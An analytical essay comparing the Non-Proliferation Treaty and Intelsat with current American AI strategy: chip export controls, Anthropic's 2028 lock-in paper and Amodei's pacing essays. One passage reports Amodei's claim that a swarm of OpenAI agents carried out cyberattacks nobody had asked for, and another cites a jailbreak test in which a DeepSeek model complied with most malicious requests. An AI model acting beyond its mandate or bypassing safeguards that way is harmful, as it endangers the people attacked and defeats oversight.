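On 1 July 1968, twenty-two years after the Baruch Plan, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which openly favoured both of them. The treaty recognises five countries as nuclear-weapon states and forbids every other member to acquire nuclear weapons. It now has 191 parties. In 1964, American allies had joined Intelsat, a consortium for running communications satellites, although an American company held 61 percent of the votes. The countries that accepted an inferior position in these agreements knew they were doing so, and most had good reasons.

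### Two classes and a cut-off date

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. The cutoff fell 18 months before the signing, so no government could qualify by rushing a test. The table gives the main duties of nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states.

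| Article | Nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Will not give nuclear weapons to anyone, or help a non-nuclear country to get them | Will not receive or make nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them |
| III | No inspections required at home; may export nuclear material to non-nuclear countries only under safeguards | Accept safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on all peaceful nuclear material; same export rule |
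| IV | Have a right to peaceful nuclear energy and will help others to develop it | Have the same right and the same duty if they are able to help |
| VI | Will negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and disarm | Make the same promise |

Article VI sets no deadline, no limit on warheads and no penalty. In 1946 Henry Wallace had wanted the United States to commit to destroying its bombs at a fixed time, but the non-nuclear countries got no such commitment in 1968. The treaty did not freeze the nuclear arsenals either, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing until the 1980s.

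The treaty's amendment rule makes the cut-off date hard to change. A majority of the parties must approve any amendment, and that majority must include all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's board. Any one of the five can therefore block an amendment that would recognize a sixth nuclear-weapon state.

The followers did win a limit on the treaty's duration. American and Soviet negotiators had wanted it to be permanent, but Italy and other allies objected. Article X instead provided for a conference after 25 years, at which a majority would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

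### Why most countries signed

The political scientist Daniel Verdier describes the treaty as a purchase. In Verdier (2008), *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, the superpowers buy other countries' right to build bombs, and the price depends on each country's quarrel with its neighbours. A country that arms while its rival does not gains *z*, which is larger the more intense the rivalry, and pays *c* to build the weapons. If only the rival arms, the country loses *z*. If both arm, each is simply poorer by *c*. The superpowers offer a reward *a* for joining and impose a penalty *d* for staying out, so joining is worthwhile when

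*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*

Suppose bombs cost 4 units. A country with a rivalry of 3 will sign without any inducement, one with a rivalry of 6 needs a reward and penalty worth a combined 2, and one with a rivalry of 12 needs 8. A uniform offer generous enough for the third country would waste money on the first two, while negotiating separately with a hundred governments would take a great deal of diplomacy. Verdier concludes that the cheapest method is to offer a standard treaty to countries that want little, negotiate private deals with those that want more, and exclude and punish those that are too expensive to win over.

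The superpowers also have to deter cheating. Suppose a cheat escapes detection with probability *q*, and otherwise loses the reward *a* and suffers a penalty *s*. Under these payoffs, a member whose rival complies will stay honest when (1 − *q*)(*a* + *s*) ≥ *z* − *c*. With even odds of detection, the country with a rivalry of 6 needs a reward and penalty together worth 4 instead of 2.

Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco belong to Verdier's first group. They had no serious nuclear rival, and signing gave them access to American fuel for research reactors. American nuclear weapons already protected Norway and the other American allies in Europe, and most of Eastern Europe relied on Soviet weapons in the same way.

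Some allies needed more persuasion. When South Korea announced that it would buy a French plant for separating plutonium, the United States threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction, and promised to keep its troops in the country. South Korea dropped the purchase. The United States put similar pressure on Taiwan in 1975 and 1976.

Fear of armed neighbours gave countries a reason to sign even if they expected little from the superpowers. Tage Erlander, the Swedish prime minister, told the Americans in 1963 that Sweden could develop a bomb fairly quickly and did not want to, but that its decision would depend on whether West Germany got one. Sweden gave up that option by signing the NPT, but West Germany also signed and agreed not to acquire the bomb. Much of what a non-nuclear state gained from the treaty therefore came from other non-nuclear states,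 and didn't depend on the five nuclear powers ever disarming.

### Collusion between the superpowers

Verdier's model treats the nuclear powers as a single buyer, so it does not explain how two enemies came to act together. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) starts from two older explanations of the treaty: that a cartel forced its terms on weaker countries, or that those countries willingly accepted a grand bargain, giving up the option of nuclear weapons in return for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament.

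Coe and Vaynman argue that the cartel and the bargain depended on each other. The superpowers could manage to coerce a few countries only because most complied willingly, and those countries needed assurance that somebody would stop the rest. Neither superpower wanted to coerce alone, since it would carry the burden while the other took advantage. Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement collusion because the two governments reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and imposed its burdens on certain other countries. Using data on how the superpowers reacted to countries that refused to join or broke the rules, they conclude, contrary to earlier studies, that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

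The timing is more disputed. In the 1950s each superpower saw some advantage in letting chosen allies have the bomb. Coe and Vaynman argue that both changed their minds because France became a difficult NATO member once it had nuclear weapons, and China turned against Moscow. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, reviewing their work in Maddux and Labrosse's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), thinks the cause was the Soviet Union reaching strategic parity with the United States. In his view, once each superpower could devastate the other, both wanted to stabilise Europe, and for Moscow that meant keeping nuclear weapons away from West Germany.

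Nuti cites a Soviet diplomat at the UN who said that the treaty was directed against West Germany and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. Soviet officials resented India's criticism of the treaty in 1967 and 1968 because it might encourage West Germany to refuse too. By the time India tested a nuclear device in 1974, West Germany had signed the treaty, and the Soviet Union did not criticise the test.

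The United States also made exceptions. After failing to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from developing nuclear weapons, it urged them not to test or announce them. Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, said the United States still objected to Pakistan's programme but would set the matter aside for the time being. Nuti's account explains these exceptions better than a general policy of collusion does. Coe and Vaynman better explain why joint action mattered: a country under pressure from one superpower could otherwise have turned to the other.

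Both accounts help explain why the NPT succeeded where the Baruch Plan failed. The 1946 plan would have required the Soviet Union, the leading power's main rival, to stay inferior during a long transition, whereas the NPT gave it the same privileged status as the United States. The Soviet Union had its own reasons to enforce the rules, and the countries that had to renounce weapons could not easily play the superpowers off against each other. But France and China stayed out until 1992, even though the treaty recognised their arsenals.

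The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that competition between the United States, China and Russia is eroding the non-proliferation regime their cooperation once supported. *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) argues that American pressure on would-be nuclear powers is also becoming less effective.

### India's objection and the supplier group

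India had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China had tested a bomb in 1964. The treaty's cut-off date let China keep its weapons and would have barred India from having any. Indian governments objected that the rules stopped weapons from spreading to new countries but let existing arsenals grow, and that only the countries without bombs had to admit inspectors. In Verdier's terms, India's rivalry was too intense for anything the superpowers were willing to offer to persuade it to join.

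Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended his country's 1998 nuclear tests in an article titled "Against Nuclear Apartheid". The historian Shane Maddock's 2010 book, *Nuclear Apartheid*, describes an American-led hierarchy in which NATO allies and Israel ranked below Washington and the former colonies were shut out. The charge of apartheid fits the treaty's enforcement better than its cut-off date, since Washington was much more tolerant of an Israeli bomb than of most others. It does not fit the date very well, because the date admitted China and excluded West Germany, Japan and Italy.

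The nuclear device India tested in 1974 used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had not signed the NPT, so it had not violated it. The following year, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export rules. France joined although it was still outside the NPT. West Germany, Japan and Canada had nuclear industries but no nuclear weapons, so they gained a say in the restrictions that other countries without nuclear weapons would face.

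These restrictions limited access to inputs, on top of the treaty's own rules. The NPT had let non-members buy nuclear material if they accepted safeguards on just the plants that used it. As Verdier explains, the United States and the Soviet Union dominated the supply of nuclear fuel until 1977 and began to demand safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities, which removed the advantage of not signing. Members also had a grievance, because Article IV promised them the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful technology and the sellers now decided among themselves what was too dangerous to sell.

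The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main restriction in 2008, at American urging. India could then buy foreign reactors and fuel while keeping its bombs, although the NPT's non-nuclear members had renounced weapons to get the same access. By then the United States valued India as a partner, and the group could change its rules without amending the NPT.

### From 25 years to no limit

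The conference due after 25 years was the non-nuclear countries' best formal opportunity to demand more. They made up nearly all the membership, and the decision needed only a simple majority. They could have chosen a series of fixed extensions and reviewed progress on disarmament before each one. Instead, on 11 May 1995, the conference extended the treaty indefinitely.

In return, the nuclear powers accepted a stronger review process and disarmament aims that included a ban on nuclear tests by 1996. The conference also adopted a resolution on creating a zone in the Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, according to America's Best History. Negotiators finished the test ban on time, but it has never entered into force, and the zone has not been established.

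The non-nuclear states probably had less leverage than the voting rules gave them on paper, because a country that had signed to keep its neighbours from arming could not comfortably threaten to let the treaty expire. Still, indefinite extension meant that the nuclear powers would never again need the non-nuclear states' consent to renew the treaty.

Washington and Moscow have cut their combined nuclear stockpiles by more than four-fifths since the 1980s, so Verdier is too harsh in writing that the United States and the Soviet Union never kept their promise to pursue disarmament. But they made those cuts on their own timetable, and each still has thousands of warheads.

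In July 2017, 122 countries voted for another treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which they had written without the nuclear-armed countries. It bans the possession, use and threatened use of nuclear weapons, so every member has the same limit, zero. A nuclear-armed country may join if it agrees to destroy its weapons by a fixed deadline. The treaty entered into force in January 2021, but no nuclear-armed country or NATO member has joined, so its equal terms bind only countries that had no nuclear weapons to give up.

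The members of the NPT review it every five years, and their latest conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, did not put his fourth draft forward because he knew it lacked consensus. He said a very important reason was a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) cites diplomats as saying that the United States insisted on keeping the reference and Iran rejected it. Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under international safeguards. The American delegate accused Iran of holding the other members hostage, and the British delegate said Iran had failed to cooperate fully with inspectors for more than two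 decades.

By that point the draft had already lost much of its disarmament language. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the deletions included criticism of countries expanding or modernising their arsenals and a call for a successor to New START, the last American-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The conference president also dropped the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the lack of an agreed document on both the Iran war and the five nuclear powers' resistance to serious disarmament talks. The Iran dispute explains the outcome more directly, but because of that resistance, an agreed document would have committed the nuclear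 powers to little.

The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to fail to reach agreement, which had never happened before (Elbahtimy 2026, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*). The United States had blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle Eastern zone, and Russia did so in 2022 over references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. Six months after the 2026 conference, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found the members still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The treaty's obligations still remain in force, and the next review is due in 2031.

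### Intelsat and the American majority

Intelsat, which some writers on AI now cite as a model, began on 20 August 1964 as a commercial venture to build a single worldwide system of communications satellites. The initial agreement took effect for 11 participants, including Britain, Japan, West Germany and the Vatican, according to Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010). The American member was the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company created under a 1962 law.

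Each Intelsat member's quota determined its share of the costs, the ownership and the votes. The negotiators set the quotas by forecasting how much long-distance traffic each country would send by satellite. Comsat got 61 percent, and all the European members together got about 30 percent. Comsat also managed the system, so it ran the design work and prepared the contracts.

Comsat held 61 of the 100 votes, so it could win any ordinary vote by itself. But the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists 14 kinds of decision, including the choice of satellites and the approval of large contracts, that required the largest member's votes plus another 12.5, or 73.5 in total. Comsat could veto these decisions because the other members had only 39 votes between them. A united Europe could also block them,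 because the non-European members had only about 9 votes to add to Comsat's. If a dispute over the first satellites lasted 60 days, however, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 votes, and Comsat could proceed with the support of the non-European members alone.

The agreement limited how far new members could dilute the American share. Each new member would reduce everyone's quota in proportion, but the newcomers' original quotas could not exceed 17 percent in total. Comsat's 61 percent share could therefore fall no lower than about 50.6 percent (61 × 0.83), however many countries joined.

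In exchange, the followers got part-ownership of a working system much sooner than they could have built one. They could also use inventions from Intelsat contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own satellites, and the rule excluded rocket technology. Members were supposed to receive work in rough proportion to their quotas, but only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery. American companies had a long head start and won most of the contracts. By the early 1970s the United States supplied 52 percent of Intelsat's capital, and Intelsat spent 92 percent of its money in the country.

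The founders had called these arrangements interim. Article IX required a report on permanent ones by January 1969, followed by an international conference within three months, with the aim of having new terms in force by January 1970. The talks took longer, and the permanent agreement took effect on 12 February 1973. It removed Comsat's veto, capped any member's vote at 40 percent, and began to transfer management from Comsat to Intelsat's own staff. It also tied shares to use of the system, so a country could gain influence by sending more traffic. The United States was still the dominant member, as SNAC's *International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium* notes, but could no longer decide matters by itself.

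### Symphonie and the European rocket

Even after the renegotiation, European countries could not launch a communications satellite without American help. In September 1965 President Lyndon Johnson had approved a directive to withhold assistance that would significantly encourage other countries to develop their own communications satellites. The United States would help only if the recipient promised in writing to follow Intelsat's rules. This input control protected both Intelsat and American manufacturers from competition.

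In 1968, France and West Germany asked NASA to launch Symphonie, a pair of communications satellites they were developing. NASA offered to do so for a fee if both sides could agree that the project was experimental. The project's directors took this as a refusal to launch any later commercial version, and decided to use a European rocket even though it would cost more and might not work.

The new Intelsat agreement seemed to offer a way out, because it allowed members to run regional satellites. Members had to show that these were technically compatible with Intelsat and would not do it significant economic harm, but Intelsat's findings would not bind them. In October 1970, U. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, wrote that the United States would launch a European satellite unless Intelsat made a negative finding. The Europeans understood this to mean that two-thirds of the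 members would have to object. In February 1971 he wrote that two-thirds would have to approve, which meant that Europe needed the votes of 52 of the 77 members instead of 26. The United States had given up its veto inside Intelsat, but it regained part of that power through its control of rockets.

The European rocket meant for Symphonie failed in November 1971, and its sponsors cancelled it in April 1973. France and West Germany had to return to NASA and accepted its terms in June 1974. The contract restricted Symphonie to experimental and humanitarian purposes (Badenoch, *The unfinished Symphonie*), which prevented it from competing with Intelsat.

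European governments had already endorsed the rocket that became Ariane in July 1973, before the final Symphonie contract. The 1968 offer and the argument over launch conditions that followed partly influenced their decision, but the final contract came too late to do so. France had also wanted its own rocket for years, as part of Charles de Gaulle's policy of independence from Washington, while Britain preferred to buy cheaper American launches. Doubts about American launches strengthened the French case, and Ariane went on to win most of the world's commercial launch market. The launch restrictions kept Symphonie out of commercial service, but they also helped create a competitor to American rockets.

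### What the followers received

The table compares the terms of the two agreements.

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of a member's rank | Whether it had tested a bomb before 1967 | Forecast traffic at first, actual use from 1973 |
| Way for a follower to rise | None | Send more traffic |
| Scheduled decision | After 25 years, on the treaty's duration only | After about five years, on the whole arrangement |
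| What followers received | Civilian technology, neighbours without bombs, a promise of disarmament, and in some cases protection by a superpower | Satellite service, part-ownership, votes, and free use of some inventions |
| What they failed to get | A deadline for disarmament, or control over export rules | A proportional share of contracts, or rocket technology |

The United States risked less in Intelsat, where the worst outcome was lost business. It also needed its partners more, because a satellite link across the Atlantic is useless without a ground station at the other end. NASA officials warned in the 1960s that Intelsat's health depended partly on its main members feeling like partners rather than puppets.

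The renegotiation date in the Intelsat agreement would not have been enough by itself to win American concessions. The interim terms stayed in force until the members replaced them, so the United States kept its majority for three years beyond the target date. It made concessions because the Europeans might otherwise have built a separate system, and some American officials feared that Intelsat would break up. The non-nuclear countries could make no comparable threat in 1995, because a Swedish or Egyptian government that left the NPT to protest against American and Russian arsenals would have alarmed its own neighbours first.

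## AI strategies that secure the lead first and negotiate afterwards

The United States negotiated over satellites and nuclear weapons while it was ahead of most other countries. Several American writers on AI would postpone serious negotiations until the American lead is larger. To widen it, they would use export controls to keep advanced chips from China, so that Chinese companies train weaker models. American companies could then use part of the lead for safety work without China overtaking them, and the US government could negotiate with China from a position of strength.

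### From the atomic monopoly to chip controls

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the American atomic monopoly as a precedent in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought the United States could have exploited it by threatening or attacking the Soviet nuclear industry or, less brutally, by bargaining for a world government that had no vetoes and held the only nuclear weapons. He worried that the first project to build superintelligence might gain a much greater advantage than the bomb gave the United States, perhaps enough to dominate the world.

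Two 2024 proposals would use the AI lead to recruit other countries. In *Chips for Peace*, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe suggested that the United States and its allies use their control of the chip supply chain to found a club whose members would regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits, and cooperate to stop outsiders from undercutting them. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an "entente" of democracies that would deny chips to adversaries, use AI to gain military superiority, and share its benefits with countries that supported them. Eventually the remaining adversaries would be better off if they accepted the same offer and stopped competing. Amodei wrote little about limits on the coalition, whereas O'Keefe's club would limit its members' AI from the start.

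In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, a former official named McGuire recalls that the Biden administration expected "scaling laws" to hold, meaning that models would keep improving predictably with more compute. If so, whoever had the most chips would lead. In September 2022, national security adviser Jake Sullivan said the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips, and the next month the government banned sales of the best AI chips to China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the thinking behind such controls, especially the belief that the first country to build roughly human-level AI wins.

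### The diffusion rule and its repeal

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration extended chip controls to most of the world with its "AI diffusion rule", which sorted countries into three groups. The table gives the main limits, as reported in the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The rule counted chips in units of the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia.

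| Group | Examples | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | Britain, Japan | Almost unrestricted |
| Middle group | India, Israel, Poland | About 1,700 H100s per company each year without a licence; 50,000 per country from 2025 to 2027, or double that for governments that signed an agreement with Washington |
| Countries under an arms embargo | China, Russia | None |

Data centre companies could exceed these caps if they met strict security standards, but they still could not build the largest data centres in most of the world. American cloud companies also had to keep most of their advanced chips in the United States. A middle-group government could negotiate a higher cap, but the rule mentioned no way to join the close allies. The Carnegie Endowment warned that this made the policy look like a permanent exclusion of poorer countries. India had objected to the Non-Proliferation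 Treaty's fixed classes on similar grounds, although it had been free to stay outside that treaty.

The Trump administration announced the rule's repeal on 13 May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. That July, it let Nvidia resume selling the H20, a weaker AI chip, to China. Phenomenal World (2025) quotes security experts and former officials who called the decision "a strategic misstep" that endangered the American lead.

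The law still left a large gap because it covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Chinese companies could legally rent computing power from foreign data centres with chips they were not allowed to buy. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

### Anthropic's plan to lock in a lead

In May 2026 Anthropic set out the strategy in a paper called *2028*, which describes two scenarios for that year. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. In the other, Chinese models are a few months behind and catching up. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in" the larger lead if they tighten chip controls and stop Chinese companies from copying American models through distillation. It also wants Washington to promote American AI abroad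 so that Chinese companies have fewer markets to compete in.

The case rests mainly on compute. Anthropic's paper cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. These figures compare the output of two companies, so they exclude the American chips that Chinese developers smuggle, rent or buy under licence. Huawei's output could also still grow rapidly, as long as Nvidia's grows twice as fast. According to another study cited in the paper, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as the Chinese AI sector could use, but only if Washington tightens its controls.

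Anthropic expects the advantage in chips to compound. Companies with more compute can run more experiments and find better algorithms, then use their stronger models to help develop the next ones. A lead gained this way could outlast the export controls that produced it.

The paper gives two reasons why a large lead would make AI safer. First, in a close race, companies feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments hesitate to regulate. Second, according to Anthropic, Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When tested with a common method of bypassing safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

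Anthropic also claims that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. The paper gives no historical example of this. In its favourable scenario, American companies are still releasing models with dramatic improvements in 2028 rather than slowing down, and democracies use the extra time to write the rules.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies. Its Chinese competitors sell cheaper models, and measures against distillation would protect its products from imitation. The political scientist Dave Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race while it prepared to sell shares to the public, and that it had told investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to check its figures, but it is only weak evidence about whether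 chip controls work. Some of Amodei's later proposals would slow Anthropic down and reduce its revenue.

### What the pacing essays ask for

Amodei went further in September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to slow down. He had seen little use for a pause when people first proposed one in 2023. Older models, he wrote, had been too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, but current models were good subjects for study. He also wrote that AI had been speeding up AI research since about the summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* followed in November.

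The table shows what Amodei asks for in his two essays. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) gives the chip demands in the first essay, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the chip bills that Amodei backs in the second.

| Addressee | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| American companies | Give outside evaluators the access of an employee; agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Assess risks when training or internal use of a new model begins; wait before using a much stronger model to improve its successors |
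| Washington | Remove legal obstacles to coordination; sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment; act against smuggling and remote access | Make the companies' duties law; gain the power to block training and releases; pass the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security bills |
| China | Coordinate with democracies, with verification | Coordinate on safety while American export controls stay in place |

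The November essay suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. Amodei had considered capping the compute that companies use for research, but he now prefers to block models that reach a certain capability without matching safeguards, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026). A company could then move faster by making its models safer.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of Chinese projects, because a Chinese lead would enable China to dominate them militarily. Export controls therefore make the slowdown possible, since a larger lead gives American companies more time to slow down. China would have to cooperate on safety without any relief from the controls, and its commerce ministry attacked the September essay within two days.

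Amodei still rejects a general pause. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that in December he said he would support one only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. A complete freeze would keep the American lead at its current size.

### Does denial slow China down?

Some of the best evidence that chip controls hurt Chinese AI companies comes from their own executives. Anthropic cites executives who name the shortage of compute as a main constraint on their progress, including one who called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge". These executives want to buy the chips, so they have a reason to stress the shortage.

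Yet the Chinese developer Moonshot released a strong model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, almost four years after the first broad controls. Zimmermann (2026), in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*, reports that it was quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Supporters of the controls attribute such results to restricted chips that Chinese developers still manage to use. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and the Financial Times found Alibaba and ByteDance training their main models on such chips in Southeast Asia.

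Export controls normally leak. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) studies CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. The controls expanded over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. The United States has also expanded its chip controls. In 2023 it added countries in the Middle East and Central Asia, partly because chips were reaching China through them, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia.

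The controls also depend on Japan and the Netherlands, which make equipment that Chinese chip factories need. The Carnegie Endowment warns that both countries might stop cooperating if Washington also restricted its allies' access to chips.

How far denial can widen the gap depends on where Chinese progress comes from. Chip controls that cut China's own research by 40 percent would widen Epoch AI's average gap of seven months to 16.6 months in two years, which is within Anthropic's target, if China had been keeping pace entirely through its own research. The gap would grow to just 7.7 months if only a fifth of China's progress came from research and the rest from copying, which gets easier as the gap widens. In that second case, halving the rate of copying instead of cutting research would widen the gap to 12.2 months, and doing both would widen it to 13.3.

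If the copying assumption holds, Anthropic's target depends mostly on stopping distillation and other borrowing. Losing chips would also slow companies' copying, because they need compute to distil a model.

Denying China chips also gives it a reason to build its own, much as American launch restrictions strengthened the case for a European rocket. Anthropic answers that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips before the controls began, through its Made in China 2025 programme and a national investment fund. The controls therefore did not start the effort, but they may have made it more urgent and given Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. China has not yet produced a competitive supply. It still cannot buy the most advanced chip-printing machines, and it struggles to make enough high-speed memory.

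Supporters of denial need it to work only for a limited time. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra, a former White House technology official, argues that controls matter during a window in which AI may become transformative, perhaps within three years. If so, Chinese chips that become competitive in ten years would arrive too late to matter. But if AI takes longer to transform military and economic power, the United States may have helped create a rival chip industry for a temporary gain.

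### Who gets to spend the lead?

A national lead does not let any one company slow down without losing its position. Suppose American models are 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, but the best American company is only three months ahead of the next. If the best company stops for six months, it falls behind an American rival and can lose sales despite the country's lead. Much of the pressure to release models quickly would remain even if China were years behind, though Anthropic's May paper attributes that pressure to Chinese competition.

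Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that in late 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. CEO Dario Amodei said the company wanted time to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He announced the delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, which makes it harder to argue that the company would delay training only when it had no public shareholders to satisfy. OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused training its most capable models in September.

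The delay may set AI progress back by much less than six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect using its model of AI development. Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continued, so its staff could keep improving algorithms and run a better training process when pretraining resumed. The delay could still help security, because a model cannot be stolen before it exists.

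Waiting periods have a larger effect in these models because they limit the use of new AI in research. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capabilities research. The table gives the estimated effects of this wait and of Amodei's longer one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model but measures the delay to superintelligence, so its figures are not directly comparable with Lifland's.

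| Measure | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | | | 126 days |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | |

The wait applies to each model in turn, so the total delay can exceed a single waiting period. But the benefit is limited because researchers keep using the best model already available, which is usually only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the year or two he wants. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the statistician Olle Häggström calls the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless.

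Even these modest measures would cause a delay of 3.5 to 5 months, which would use up 50 to 71 percent of a seven-month lead if China kept its present pace. Lifland believes that making superintelligence safe will require many years of slowdown, more than either the present lead or Anthropic's 24 months would allow.

A lead can allow for caution only if American companies slow down together. Amodei accepts this, so he asks the US government to compel them. The evidence from 2026 is that some companies will take precautions in a close race without being compelled, but these precautions are small compared with the lead Anthropic wants to build.

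### Could the United States slow down alone?

*America First*, an essay about the campaign to slow AI development, questions the assumption that China would continue at full speed if the United States slowed down. American companies often argue that Chinese developers advance by copying American models. If so, slower American progress would leave them less to copy, and they would slow down too. The United States might then be able to control the pace of AI development without a treaty and still stay ahead.

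The table applies this argument to a seven-month lead, measured in months of American progress at today's rate. China either progresses at the current American pace through its own research, or gets only a fifth of that progress from research and the rest from copying. Each cell shows the American lead after one year and after two.

| American pace compared with today | China advances by its own research | China advances mostly by copying |
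|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4, then 1 | 5.4, then 5.0 |
| 50% | 1, then China leads by 5 | 3.7, then 2.9 |
| Complete halt | China leads by 5, then by 17 | 0.5, then China leads by 2 |

In the left-hand column, Amodei's limit holds. At half speed, the United States keeps its lead for 14 months, by which time it has slowed by a total of seven months, the size of its original lead. In the right-hand column, the follower slows as the gap shrinks, so the United States could run at half speed indefinitely without losing the lead. The United States would have to fall to a fifth of its present pace before China could overtake it.

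In its May paper, Anthropic says Chinese companies are close behind because they evade chip controls and distill American models. This suggests that American companies could slow down further than Amodei allows in his September essay without losing their lead. But the inference is stronger for distillation than for chips, because a company that relies on distillation needs new American models to imitate, whereas one with smuggled or rented chips can continue its own research while American companies wait.

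*America First* calls its argument speculation and admits that Chinese developers have invented techniques that American companies now use. Nobody has a good measurement of how much Chinese progress depends on American models. The table also assumes that China's research effort stays constant, although an American slowdown would give China an unusually good opportunity to spend more on research. The United States could test the argument by starting with a small slowdown and watching whether Chinese progress slowed too.

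The essay also suggests that companies might slow public releases while internal progress continued. That would give Chinese developers less to copy and could widen the American lead. But it would not give safety researchers more time before the most capable models existed, and Amodei's case for pacing depends on that time.

### Bargaining from strength

The nuclear record offers little support for Anthropic's belief that a big lead helps negotiations. The United States reached no agreement with the Soviet Union on atomic weapons while it had a monopoly on them, and the two countries limited their long-range missiles only when their forces were much closer in size. Large advantages did help the superpowers recruit smaller countries into the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but China in 2026 is much more like the Soviet Union in 1946 than like Mexico or Norway in 1968.

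A large lead may also make the leader less willing to offer anything. A government told that its two-year lead in AI is growing might reason like the American officials who expected a 20-year atomic monopoly.

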